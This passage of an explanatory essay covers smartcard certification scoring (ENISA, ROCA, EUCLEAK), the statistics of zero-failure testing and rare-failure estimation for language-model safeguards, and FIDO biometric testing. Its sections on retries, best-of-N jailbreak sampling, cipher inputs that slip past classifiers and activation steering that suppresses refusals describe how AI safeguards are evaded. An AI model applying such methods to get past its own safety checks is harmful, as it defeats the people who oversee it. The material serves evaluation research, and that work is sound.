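ENISA justifies adding the two scores by saying that both phases together make up the complete attack, and the first person to break a card does have to go through both. The scores are also given separately because buyers need to know how much effort an attack takes once its script is on the internet. In the example, the second attacker avoids the three weeks of expert work and only has to carry out the exploitation phase, which scores 9 points, but the card's rating is still based on the total of 23.

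Even a card rated High can be easy to break once an attack on it is published. For example, developing the attack might occupy experts in several fields for more than a month and require sensitive design information, 20 samples and several kinds of bespoke equipment. Identification then scores 5 + 7 + 4 + 1 + 7 = 24. If a proficient attacker can use the published script to break any card of that type within a day on standard equipment, exploitation adds 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The total is 31, which is enough for High.

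The extreme case is a master key shared by all cards. Whoever extracts it can put it in the script, so exploitation earns no points and identification has to supply all 31. At the other end, an attack that takes a long time on every card scores well, because the table gives more points for time in exploitation than in identification. The reason is presumably that an attacker has to spend this time again for each card. (For a language model, the script may be a paragraph of text, and repeating the attack can cost next to nothing.)

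ENISA calls a fully shared script the worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. But researchers usually publish theirs, and products already sold may be impossible to repair. Roche notes that the firmware of a YubiKey, the login token he attacked, cannot be updated.

Identification scores can also fall over time. When a laboratory invents a new kind of attack, the time and skill this took count towards the score only until a date that the certification body sets. Evaluators then treat the technique as already available. A card that scored 31 may therefore score less a few years later, even if the card itself has not changed.

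### Testing with protections removed

Some attacks would take evaluators too long on the finished product. For example, to attack a card with light pulses, they may have to try thousands of combinations of position, timing and energy, and the card may permanently disable itself whenever it detects a pulse. Evaluators can ask for an open sample, a test copy that runs their own software or lacks some of the countermeasures. They find the chip's weak spots on this copy without destroying it, then attack the real product at those spots. A related kind of test copy has a key that the evaluators know or chose, so they can tell at once whether the bytes they extract are correct.

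Real attackers might not have such copies, so the evaluators calculate the identification score twice. One calculation estimates the effort on the product as sold. The other uses the effort actually spent and adds points for the difficulty of obtaining the open sample. These are 2 points if the developer distributes samples under a non-disclosure agreement, 5 if it limits their number and gives them only to those who need them, and 9 if they never leave its premises. For the card that disables itself, the figures might be:

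| Factor | Without the open sample | With the open sample |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month: 5 | Under a week: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: 2 | Restricted: 2 |
| Samples of the product | Over 100: 3 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 3 |
| Open sample | Not used: 0 | Sensitive: 5 |
| Total | 18 | 17 |

The lower total normally counts. Exploitation, where open samples are forbidden, adds 9 points, so the attack scores 26 and the card resists Moderate attackers. If the developer had given open samples to every customer who signed an agreement, the second total would be 14 and the final score 23, and the card would resist only Enhanced-Basic attackers. The rating therefore depends partly on how well the developer guards its open samples.

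The rule of taking the lower total has one exception. An attack counts as not practical if it would be impractical without the open sample, the sample is not publicly available, and the developer formally declares that users in the field cannot reach the function the sample provides. This is reasonable only if no ordinary product can replace the open sample. ENISA therefore requires developers to look for "sibling products", similar products on the market with fewer countermeasures or more functions.

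### Three months of testing

ENISA estimates that testing a new chip from scratch for AVA_VAN.5 should take about three person-months, after the evaluators have finished analysing possible vulnerabilities. A product built on an already certified chip should take one to three. Laboratories may deviate from these estimates if they give the certification body their reasons.

An attacker can keep going for longer than an evaluator can, so evaluators sometimes have to estimate how long an unfinished attack would take to complete. If they recover one of a key's 16 bytes in ten days, and the other bytes leak in the same way, the whole key would take about 160 days. The time factor has an extra level for such cases, "over four months", worth 6 points in identification and 10 in exploitation. This is up to 3 points more than the ordinary "over a month" level, enough to raise a total from 28 to 31.

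Evaluators may use the extra level only if they understand the attack well enough to show from measurements how the time grows. Intuition or a lucky success is not enough. If the developer disputes the estimate, the laboratory has to do more testing, and it may not take time from other attacks to do so.

These rules cover attacks that are too slow to finish within the evaluation, but not attacks that the evaluators never think of trying.

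### Two flaws that certification missed

In 2017, researchers at a Czech university centre disclosed a flaw in the software that Infineon's chips used to generate keys for RSA, a widely used encryption and signature method. The chip and its firmware had an EAL5+ certificate. According to the researchers' page, CRoCS's *ROCA*, other manufacturers had built the affected chips into authentication tokens and computers. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Infineon's software generated primes that followed a pattern, which left so few possibilities that an attacker could work out the primes. According to RSA's *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), the attack needed only the public key and computing time.

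Ansper (2017), in a talk in Estonia, estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 140 years on a single processor core. With 1,000 cores, it would take about 51 days. On the current smartcard table, exploitation would score 8 points for time, 4 for a network of several hundred computers and perhaps 2 for expertise, 14 in total. CERT-EU (2017), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, reported that other researchers soon announced a faster method, in some cases more than ten times faster. A tenfold improvement cuts the time to about five days and the exploitation score from 14 to 10. Meanwhile, the Estonian authorities reconsidered the threat and decided to update 760,000 ID cards. Blocking lost cards would not have helped, because the attacker doesn't need the card and its owner therefore has no loss to report.

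EUCLEAK, Roche's 2024 attack, needs a few minutes of access to the device. It uses timing information leaked by a step called modular inversion. Infineon's software multiplied the secret number by a random 32-bit mask before this step, so the timing revealed only the masked version. But a 32-bit mask has only about 4 billion possible values, and an attacker can try them all. Infineon responded by lengthening the mask to match the numbers in the signature calculation, which are 256 bits long in the case Roche attacked.

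A rough score for EUCLEAK on the 2025 table suggests that the search was at fault rather than the scale. Identification scores 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 points, because it took an expert more than a month with public information, a handful of samples and specialised equipment. The programmable card on which Roche developed the attack counts as a sibling product, because he could load keys of his choice onto it. ENISA adds 2 points when such a product is on sale but its usefulness is not public knowledge, which brings identification to 15. Exploitation adds 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 for a day's work by a proficient attacker with specialised equipment, so the total is 24, or Enhanced-Basic. A rater who thought that repeating the attack took an expert several days would reach 27, still below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires.

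So the chips certified at AVA_VAN.5 would probably have failed on this scale if an evaluator had found the attack. About 80 evaluations missed it, but they were not independent, since many re-examined the same chip families with related versions of the same software. Evaluators also had little reason to suspect this calculation. Roche believes he was the first to show a timing attack on this form of modular inversion, and he quotes a 2020 paper that described it as safe because nobody had published such an attack.

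Roche's project also took much more calendar time than the guideline of three person-months. He began in early 2022, obtained a negative result in 2023 and closed the project. He reopened it in early 2024 and had a working attack on the programmable card by 21 March and on the YubiKey two weeks later. An evaluation might well have stopped at the negative result. But evaluators have the source code, and Roche spent much of his time reconstructing what he could have learned from it.

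The equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000, but he is confident the attack would have worked without it. Later attackers could start from his published description. Kondziela (2025) recounts in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that the security company NCC Group was asked to duplicate the attack and worked on it in late 2024. The risk depended on the software as well as the chip. According to heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack*, the BSI found that German official documents did not combine Infineon's chips with Infineon's own cryptographic software, so the attack did not affect them.

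### Judgement and unknown attacks

The scores look more exact than they are. In the worked example, the evaluators decided that a proficient attacker could repeat the attack. If they had decided that it took an expert, exploitation would have earned 2 more points, and the total of 25 would have qualified the card for AVA_VAN.4. Two competent laboratories could easily disagree about which level of expertise the attack requires.

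Judgement matters even more where evaluators have no shared catalogue of attacks. In *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025) describe how their Polish laboratory evaluated software for remote electronic signatures at AVA_VAN.5. They found no commonly recognised source of attack methods for software products, so they had to design their own tests and show that these were demanding enough. They used a scale from another certification scheme and gave one attack 29 points, above the 25 that marked the scale's top category. Eleven of those points were for critical knowledge, because the laboratory had searched the source code for weaknesses. The attack would score only 18 if an attacker found the same weakness without the code and with no more effort otherwise.

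The smartcard scheme is designed to make such judgements consistent. Evaluators have to justify each value in their report, the developer can challenge it, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree. Certification bodies also keep rated examples for comparison. These measures should reduce the differences between laboratories, although the developer has a commercial interest in a high score and attackers take no part in the process.

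The other objection is that evaluators mostly test for attacks they already know. ENISA replies that its catalogue is a minimum and encourages laboratories to look for new attacks and variants. The catalogue has nine groups, including physical manipulation, induced faults and side-channel measurements. Even the 2025 version has no separate group for flawed key generation in software, the weakness behind ROCA, though ENISA tells evaluators to consult the certification body where cryptography is involved.

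Updates also take time. Eurosmart (2024), the smartcard industry's association, complained that the procedure for changing the scheme's list of documents is cumbersome and makes it hard to keep up with the state of the art. For example, the group of national authorities that oversees the scheme endorsed version 2 of the smartcard document on 11 March 2025, but that version did not apply to new certifications until more than nine months later.

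A certificate does not guarantee a product without flaws, which is a fair defence of the scheme when the attack is worth 35 points. It does not excuse missing EUCLEAK, which scores well below the threshold on any plausible reading of the table. When a new attack is discovered, the certification body can reassess an unchanged product, and the European Commission expects it to withdraw the certificate if the product fails. This limits how long a wrong certificate stays in force after the discovery, but not the years it was in force before. The scheme has no figure for the chance that evaluators missed an attack that needs less effort than any they found.

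## What a finite number of tests can show

Evaluators can only score attacks that somebody has found. If a control runs thousands of times without a failure, a tester has nothing to score but can still calculate an upper limit on how often the control fails. The calculation is simple, but its assumptions are hard to meet. One assumption is that the test inputs are representative of the inputs the control will face in use, and an attacker deliberately violates it by searching for inputs that make the control fail.

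### The limit after a clean run

Suppose a control fails each test independently with the same unknown probability $p$. It then passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. A control with a 1% failure probability passes 100 tests in a row 37% of the time, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence that the failure probability is lower than 1%. The same control passes 500 tests in a row less than 1% of the time.

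To get an upper confidence bound, the tester chooses a small probability $\alpha$, usually 5% or 1%, and finds the failure probability at which a clean run would have had exactly that chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln \alpha}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Since $-\ln 0.05$ is 3.0 and $-\ln 0.01$ is 4.6, the bound is about $3/n$ at 95% confidence and $4.6/n$ at 99%. Solving for $n$ gives the number of clean tests that a claim needs:

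| Claimed failure probability | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| below 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| below 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| below 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| below 10⁻⁵ | about 300,000 | about 461,000 |

A 95% confidence level means that testers who follow the procedure will set a bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is (1% for a 99% level). The confidence level is not the probability that the control being tested meets the bound. That probability also depends on how good the control was likely to be before testing.

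A single failure raises the 95% bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, and a second raises it to $6.3/n$. A tester who wants to show a rate below 10⁻⁴ and sees one failure therefore needs about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000, and should decide before starting how many failures to allow. If the tester fixes the fault, the old count no longer applies, because the repaired control is a different one. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long run without failures can then restore confidence. Retraining a learned control can change its response to any input, so the count has to restart at zero, preferably with new test cases.

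A series of tests with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, though people often report the rate as zero. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, mention an evaluation in which an OpenAI model showed none of the misbehaviour under test in 2,800 runs. At 95% confidence, the model could still misbehave in up to 0.11% of runs. Their own example is a language model that writes code to compare two secret tokens, where the code's running time sometimes leaks information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures either before or after security training, so they could not show whether the training had helped. Establishing that it had helped took a few hundred thousand runs.

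### What retries do

The same formula applies when an attacker can try again. A control that misses one attempt in 10,000 has a $(1-10^{-4})^{10{,}000}$, or 37%, chance of stopping all of 10,000 independent attempts, so the chance that at least one gets through is 63%.

A clean run therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who gets as many attempts as the tester did. If $p$ is at the 95% bound, then $(1-p)^n$ is 0.05, and an attacker who makes $n$ further attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep the chance of a breach in 10,000 attempts below 1 in 1,000, the failure probability per attempt has to be below 10⁻⁷, which takes about 30 million clean tests to show. A retry limit greatly reduces the number of tests needed. With five attempts, as on a phone with Face ID, a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ is low enough, which takes 15,000 clean tests to show.

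Real retries are rarely independent. A classifier gives the same request the same score each time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a blocked request, but a language model's output is usually partly random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and answer it the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always used its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

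Some requests are also far more likely to succeed than others, which slows the attacker down, because the requests that survive many attempts tend to be the hard ones. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $R_n$ is the share of requests that the model still resists after $n$ attempts each, then for large $n$ and $N$

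$$R_N \approx R_n \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ is one of the distribution's two parameters and testers estimate it from the first $n$ attempts. Suppose $a$ is 0.4 and the model resists half of the requests after 100 attempts. It should then resist about 20% of them after 1,000. If every request had the same success probability, only 0.1% would hold out that long.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They found that the best attack can depend on the number of attempts. With one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the text was less successful than a more elaborate attack, but it had become more successful by the fifteenth attempt.

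### Why testing cannot demonstrate extremely low failure rates

The most frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test for very low failure rates. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A tester running one copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, the tester would need to run the test three times as long without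 a failure.

Finding and removing bugs does not shorten the test enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing bugs reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 after the first bug to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extrapolating this trend, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Bugs that often cause failures show up early, so those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of operation.

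They also ask what a clean run should lead someone to expect. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer has no prior opinion about that rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the system has an even chance of surviving 1,000 more and about one chance in 1,000 of surviving a million. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who starts with a strong opinion needs less testing, but the conclusion then comes mostly from that opinion. In one example, someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before testing starts.

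These results concern what people can demonstrate about reliability. Some systems achieve very high reliability. US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence came from many copies running for years, and nobody has such evidence before release. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but also states that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

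Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and take little time to test. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to expect one failure at their target rate. Many learned controls also run quickly, and a computer can put a million requests through a classifier overnight, but suitable test cases are scarce. In the illustration of a classifier that receives 100 prohibited requests a day, collecting 30,000 real ones would take 300 days even if somebody recognised every one. Developers therefore write test requests themselves or generate them with another model, and have to argue that these resemble the real ones.

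### Adding limited prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a control before they test it, such as how its predecessors performed. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with test results, but the standard method needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, and choosing a distribution for convenience can add confidence that neither the knowledge nor the tests justify.

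Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs that they can defend. It then reports the result for the least favourable of all the prior distributions consistent with those beliefs.

For a small case, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a classifier misses at most one attack in 10,000, and has no opinion on how the remaining 10% is distributed. The goal is 99% confidence in a miss rate of at most one in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 10⁻⁴, where a good control is most likely to fail a test and lose credit. It puts the 10% just above 10⁻³, where a bad control is hardest to expose. After $n$ clean tests, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of at least

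$$\frac{0.9\,(1-10^{-4})^n}{0.9\,(1-10^{-4})^n + 0.1\,(1-10^{-3})^n}$$

This reaches 99% at $n = 2{,}663$. By then the good control would have passed every test with probability 77% and the bad one with probability 7%. The bound without prior knowledge needs 4,603 tests, so the assessor's belief saves about 1,900. If the assessor had been only 50% confident, the method would have required 5,103 tests, more than the ordinary bound. (The two methods answer different questions, so neither figure is wrong.)

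The saving depends on where the 90% comes from. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for judging a development process by its record. After $k$ successes in $k$ projects, and with no other knowledge, the probability that the next project succeeds is $(k+1)/(k+2)$, so eight successes in eight projects give 90%. But someone must have shown that each of the eight earlier classifiers missed at most one attack in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 tests without a miss per classifier at 95% confidence. The new classifier must also be similar enough to belong in the same series, and Littlewood and Strigini expect that assumption to fail often.

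Some versions of the method make predictions about future operation. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure. For example, if an assessor is 90% confident that a program contains no faults, then after $n$ clean runs the chance of any failure in the next $n$ is at most 2.6%. The observer with no prior opinion puts it at 50%. Being 90% confident of no faults makes sense for a short program that someone may have written perfectly, but not for a typical learned control, which everyone expects to make some errors.

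### Four assumptions behind the bound

The zero-failure bound assumes that the tests are independent, the control does not change, each result is judged correctly, and the test inputs match those in use.

Tests often come in families. A tester may write 300 harmful requests and have a language model reword each one 100 times, which makes 30,000 tests. If the rewordings of a request always succeed or fail together, there are really only 300 tests and the 95% bound is 1%, not 10⁻⁴. The truth is usually somewhere in between. (Testers of face recognition face the same problem with repeated photos of one person, and deal with it by resampling whole people, a form of bootstrapping.)

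Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warns that ignoring even slight dependence between tests can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds, oddly, that if a conservative assessor allows for dependence, additional failure-free runs eventually reduce the assessor's confidence.

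A control that fails each test independently with probability 1 in 10,000 has only a 0.005% chance of passing 100,000 tests in a row. Suppose instead, as an extreme case, that a control has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being broken, and that it fails every test if it is broken and passes every test if it is not. It has a 99.9% chance of passing all 100,000. A very long run of passes therefore suggests that the tests are repeating one another, in which case they provide little information.

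The control must also stay fixed, so a developer who updates a classifier every two weeks has two weeks in which each bound applies.

A person or program must judge whether each result is a failure. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the 95% bound doubles to $6/n$. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will report about 30 false failures in 30,000 tests of a perfect control, and people must check each one.

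For language models, the choice of judge can greatly affect the measured success rate of an attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which attackers repeated each harmful request unchanged. The success rate was 100% according to a judge that looked only for phrases of refusal, 50% according to a language model that graded the content of the answers, and 42% according to an informal manual review.

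The remaining assumption is that the tester knows the operational profile (the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use) and draws test inputs from it. Littlewood and Strigini stress that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. Small changes in the inputs can change the figure greatly. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for one paraphrase of that question it was 19%.

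### Why an attacker breaks the last assumption

If inputs fall into groups, and group $i$ has share $w_i$ of the traffic and failure probability $p_i$, a test on representative inputs measures the average

$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

A representative test measures the average miss rate over ordinary use, but an attacker can choose which kind of request to send. Suppose a classifier misses one prohibited request in 100,000 when the request is in plain language, but one in ten when it is in a certain cipher. If one prohibited request in 10,000 uses the cipher, the average miss rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The classifier would then have a 55% chance of missing nothing in a representative test of 30,000 prohibited requests, and the tester would correctly report a rate below 10⁻⁴. An attacker who uses the cipher would need ten attempts on average to get a request past the classifier.

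A larger test doesn't solve this. With 300,000 representative requests, the tester would probably see a few failures and could then fix the weakness. But an attacker can then try an even rarer input, or one that no user has ever sent and that therefore has zero weight in the profile. Attackers also learn from each attempt. For example, Pozzobon and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to find better and better settings for their electromagnetic pulse.

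The bound does apply to attackers who have little influence over the input. A thief who holds a stolen phone up to his own face is close to a random draw from the population, which is why Apple can state the probability that a random person could unlock the phone. The bound also applies where the defender supplies the randomness, as with the noise added for smoothing certificates for neural networks. If an attacker searches for inputs that defeat the control, testers have to search for them too, as they do in expert attack tests.

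### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Direct sampling is wasteful when failures are rare, because nearly every test passes. Importance sampling uses a different source of cases, one in which failures are common, and corrects for the difference. If the tester draws $k$ cases $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from a distribution $q$ instead of the real distribution $p$, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

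$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Angell and colleagues made unsafe versions of language models by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations, which makes refusals less likely. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer once in 20 tries and the original gives it once in 200,000, each occurrence in the unsafe version's samples counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, where the same number of direct samples would most likely contain no failures. However, some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and the comparison used only 10,000 direct samples per request, which is too few to check estimates that low.

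In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a model choose one particular word or word fragment next. They could check much smaller probabilities, between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, because they used tiny models with one to four layers and could compare the estimates with 4.3 billion direct samples. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, and direct sampling with that many runs would usually have found no examples.

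Two of Wu and Hilton's methods use importance sampling and search for inputs that trigger the output. Another method, which doesn't search, splits each recorded internal activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, but they remain interested in methods that avoid a search, since the probability of a failure can be easy to estimate even when an input that causes it is practically impossible to find, as would be the case for a model that computes a cryptographic hash.

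Importance sampling gives wrong estimates when the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Reichherzer and colleagues measured this on programming tasks. In one task, direct sampling found 21 failures at a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and none of those failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures. Two importance-sampling estimates were 60 to 80 times too low. Their 95% intervals also excluded the true value, because an interval calculated from a sample cannot account for kinds of failure missing from that sample.

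One method for estimating rare failure rates reverses the change that security training made to the model's word probabilities, and keeps going until failures are common. It counts the failures there, uses the probabilities of the failing outputs to calculate how fast the failure rate is changing, and extrapolates back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, at rates down to about 10⁻⁵. The method needed around 1,000 labelled outputs, where direct measurement can need hundreds of thousands. Its misses included one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high. All the evidence comes from short pieces of code written by one model, Qwen3-8B.

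Multilevel splitting approaches a rare failure in stages. The tester needs a score for how close each case comes to failing, and sets a series of rising levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which is failure itself:

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(s \ge L_1) \times P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \times \dots \times P(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1})$$

If one case in ten at each level reaches the next, six levels correspond to a probability of one in a million. At each level, the algorithm discards the cases that fall short, copies the rest and varies the copies at random, so the test does not depend on a one-in-a-million event occurring in a single draw.

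In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal activations of Wu and Hilton's small models. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero because its search found no input that produced them. Splitting came closest to the true values on the whole, but individual estimates varied widely, and some were far too low where the assumed distribution of activations had the wrong tails. Wu and Hilton's recombination method usually overestimated, but it scored better than splitting when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety assessor might. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) extend rare-event sampling to complete outputs, but their experiments measure the readability of stories rather than harm, according to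 Angell and colleagues.

### Forecasting the worst request

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst of the many requests after release will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability $p$ that each test request will produce the unwanted behaviour, which can be tiny but still measurable. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the highest values follow a simple pattern under fairly general conditions. In the paper's version, $-\ln p$ for the worst of $n$ requests falls as a power of $n$.

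Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.005% probability $p$ of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.7% probability. Then $-\ln p$ falls from 10 to 5 as the number of requests grows tenfold. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the worst request in 10,000 will have a probability of about 8%, and the worst in 100,000 about 29%. A developer who had seen no failure would therefore have reason to expect one. Jones and colleagues fit the line for this extrapolation to the ten highest-scoring test requests.

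The forecasts used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as many. For the probability that Claude models would produce specific dangerous instructions, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If these figures describe the same forecasts, the 28% outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts were more accurate in some other settings. For multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, partly because the probabilities were much higher and had less room to vary.

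Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the same forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the forecast works only if the tail keeps following the line beyond the test data and the test set includes the kinds of request that turn out worst. If one request in a million belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test set of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none, and the line will describe only the others.

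Their remedy is to train the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. Such training could make a forecast more trustworthy for ordinary use, but attackers may still send requests from outside the developer's test distribution. Jones and colleagues likewise studied only attackers who do not adapt to the model.

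## Certifying a learned control: face and fingerprint recognition

Laboratories already certify learned controls that recognise faces, fingerprints, irises and voices. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes logging in without passwords, publishes the rules for one such scheme in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). Its accredited laboratories run two kinds of test. In the first, they estimate how often a product confuses two people who are not trying to deceive it. In the second, testers try to fool the product with photos, masks and moulded fingertips. Sampling statistics help much more with the first kind than with the second.

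### Three error rates and four levels

Laboratories count transactions. A transaction is one or more attempts, normally lasting no more than 30 seconds in total, that end in an accept or a reject. They measure three rates:

- The false accept rate (FAR) is the share of transactions by other people, using their own face or finger, that the product accepts.
- The false reject rate (FRR) is the share of the owner's transactions that the product rejects, including those in which the sensor never gets a usable image.
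- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of attacks with one type of fake that the product accepts.

For components of phones and other login devices, FIDO has four levels:

| Level | People in the matching test | FAR limit | FRR limit | IAPAR limit for each type of fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
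| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

The number in a level's name depends on resistance to fakes, and the plus sign means a larger and stricter matching test. Clause 3.4.3.1 of the same document conflicts with this table. There, the 1% false-accept limit applies to BioLevels 1 and 1+, and the 0.01% limit to BioLevels 2 and 2+. The clause is almost certainly wrong. BioLevel 2 requires only 25 people, who form 300 pairs, and a test of 300 pairs without a single error can only show that the rate is below about 0.54%. The section on test sizes agrees with the table. (The revision history for this version lists a fix for inconsistent levels.)

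Because the laboratory test is small, vendors at BioLevels 1 and 2 also attest to a false accept rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower, using their own data on at least 245 test subjects. The laboratory then checks whether its results are consistent with that claim. Its 25 people produce 6,000 comparisons, so a single false accept would mean a rate of 1 in 6,000 and contradict the vendor's claim.

A lower attested rate lets the vendor support more enrolled fingers. Each extra finger gives a stranger another chance of a match, so with $B$ fingers the rate becomes

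$$FAR_B = 1 - (1 - FAR)^B$$

and it may not exceed 1 in 10,000. A product with an attested rate of 1 in 50,000 can therefore have up to five enrolled fingers.

### Testing a phone on 245 people

A phone maker that wants its face unlock certified at BioLevel 2+ chooses the matching threshold before the test, and the laboratory keeps that threshold for all three measurements. Otherwise the maker could get a good false accept rate with a strict threshold and a good false reject rate with a lenient one.

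The laboratory recruits 245 people. Each enrols and then tries to unlock the phone ten times, with changes in lighting, pose and expression. The laboratory calculates the false reject rate from the rejections. The phone also saves the images from each transaction, and the laboratory later runs them offline through the matching software against everyone else's enrolment, so that people don't have to try one another's phones. To check that the offline software behaves like the phone, the laboratory first replays the owners' transactions and confirms that every decision is the same.

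The result describes an average adult. Nobody under 18 takes part, and FIDO advises against including identical twins, so the test leaves out two of the groups for which Apple warns that Face ID is less reliable. If somebody cannot enrol after three tries, the laboratory recruits another person and reports the failure separately, so the failure does not raise the false reject rate.

The false accept rate is also an average over pairs of people, and some pairs may match more often than others. Since men and women each make up 40% to 60% of the group, about half the pairs are a man and a woman. If such pairs never matched, the false accept rate between people of the same sex would be about twice the reported figure. FIDO offers an optional evaluation by age, gender and skin tone, but it covers only false rejections, which must stay below 6% in each group.

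Some products, such as Face ID, keep updating their stored data about the owner. The laboratory lets such a product finish learning from correct matches and then switches the updating off. The certificate therefore provides no evidence about later changes, such as those that occur if the phone learns from a relative whom it once accepted.

### How much 29,890 pairs can show

If the offline comparisons contain no false accept, FIDO uses the zero-failure bound. It counts each pair of people once:

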